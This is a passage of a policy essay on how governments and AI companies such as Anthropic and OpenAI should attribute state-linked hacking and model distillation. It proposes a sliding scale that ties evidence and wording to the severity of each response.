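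Repetition can make a claim based on secret evidence look better supported than it is. The September advisory seemed to confirm what Anthropic had alleged in February, but if the agencies relied mainly on Anthropic's records, the advisory added little independent evidence. Agencies can prevent this confusion by stating which findings they confirmed from their own sources.

The lawyers who worked with Chen and Coco disagreed about some of this. The Chinese members warned that blaming a state without publishing evidence makes mistakes more likely and could lead to unjustified retaliation. The warning is sound, though it also suits a government that others often accuse of hacking. The group found that no country that had published its view of the law accepted a legal duty to disclose such evidence, but Germany has said that explaining an accusation makes it more legitimate.

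A company can support an accusation without publishing all its evidence. It can describe the kinds of evidence it has, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It can let an independent investigator examine the records and publish a verdict. It can also show the accused company the main evidence before publication and print the reply.

### Do strict standards help those who hide their tracks?

It is easier to accuse a company whose employees leave their own details in requests than an intelligence agency that works through contractors and borrowed computers. If speakers named only culprits they could prove guilty, they would expose careless offenders and protect skilled ones. Chen and colleagues note that states can plan operations to stay below the legal threshold for control.

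Some writers would therefore reverse the burden of proof and require a state to show it was not responsible for an attack launched from its networks. Chen and colleagues find no basis for this in current law. Such a rule would also be easy to abuse, because an attacker anywhere could rent a server in China and leave Beijing to prove its innocence.

A better answer is to match the evidence to the consequences. Lawyers call this a sliding scale, on which a more severe response requires stronger proof. People can then act on a suspicion, as long as they call it one:

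| Step | Evidence that justifies it | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Block an account | An unusual pattern of use | "We suspect that someone is using this account to copy our model." |
| Accuse a company in public | Several separate signs that point to it | "We believe with high confidence that this company ran the accounts, for these reasons." |
| Punish the company | Evidence that it can see and contest | "The company broke this law, and it may appeal." |
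| Say that a government tolerated the act | Signs that officials knew and could have stopped it | "Officials probably knew. We do not know whether they approved." |
| Retaliate against a government | Strong evidence that ties officials to this act | "Officials ordered this, and here is how we know." |

OpenAI did something like this in 2025, when it banned accounts it only suspected of distillation. It could protect its models without first proving who owned the accounts. Under the same approach, Anthropic could have written of GTG-1002: "We believe with high confidence that this group works for the Chinese state. We have shown our evidence to the authorities but can't publish it without revealing how we detect such groups."

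Graded confidence is harder to apply in an emergency. If someone is attacking a power grid, a government may have to respond within hours on poor evidence. It can still choose steps it can undo, such as cutting off the attackers' access, over a counterattack that might hit the wrong country.

The approach also depends on people keeping the doubts when they repeat a claim. Defense One's headline left out the agencies' "likely". Speakers can reduce this risk by putting the main doubt in their own title or first sentence, for example "Six Chinese companies copied US models; government role unclear". If a suspicion turns out to be wrong, they should say so as prominently as they first raised it.
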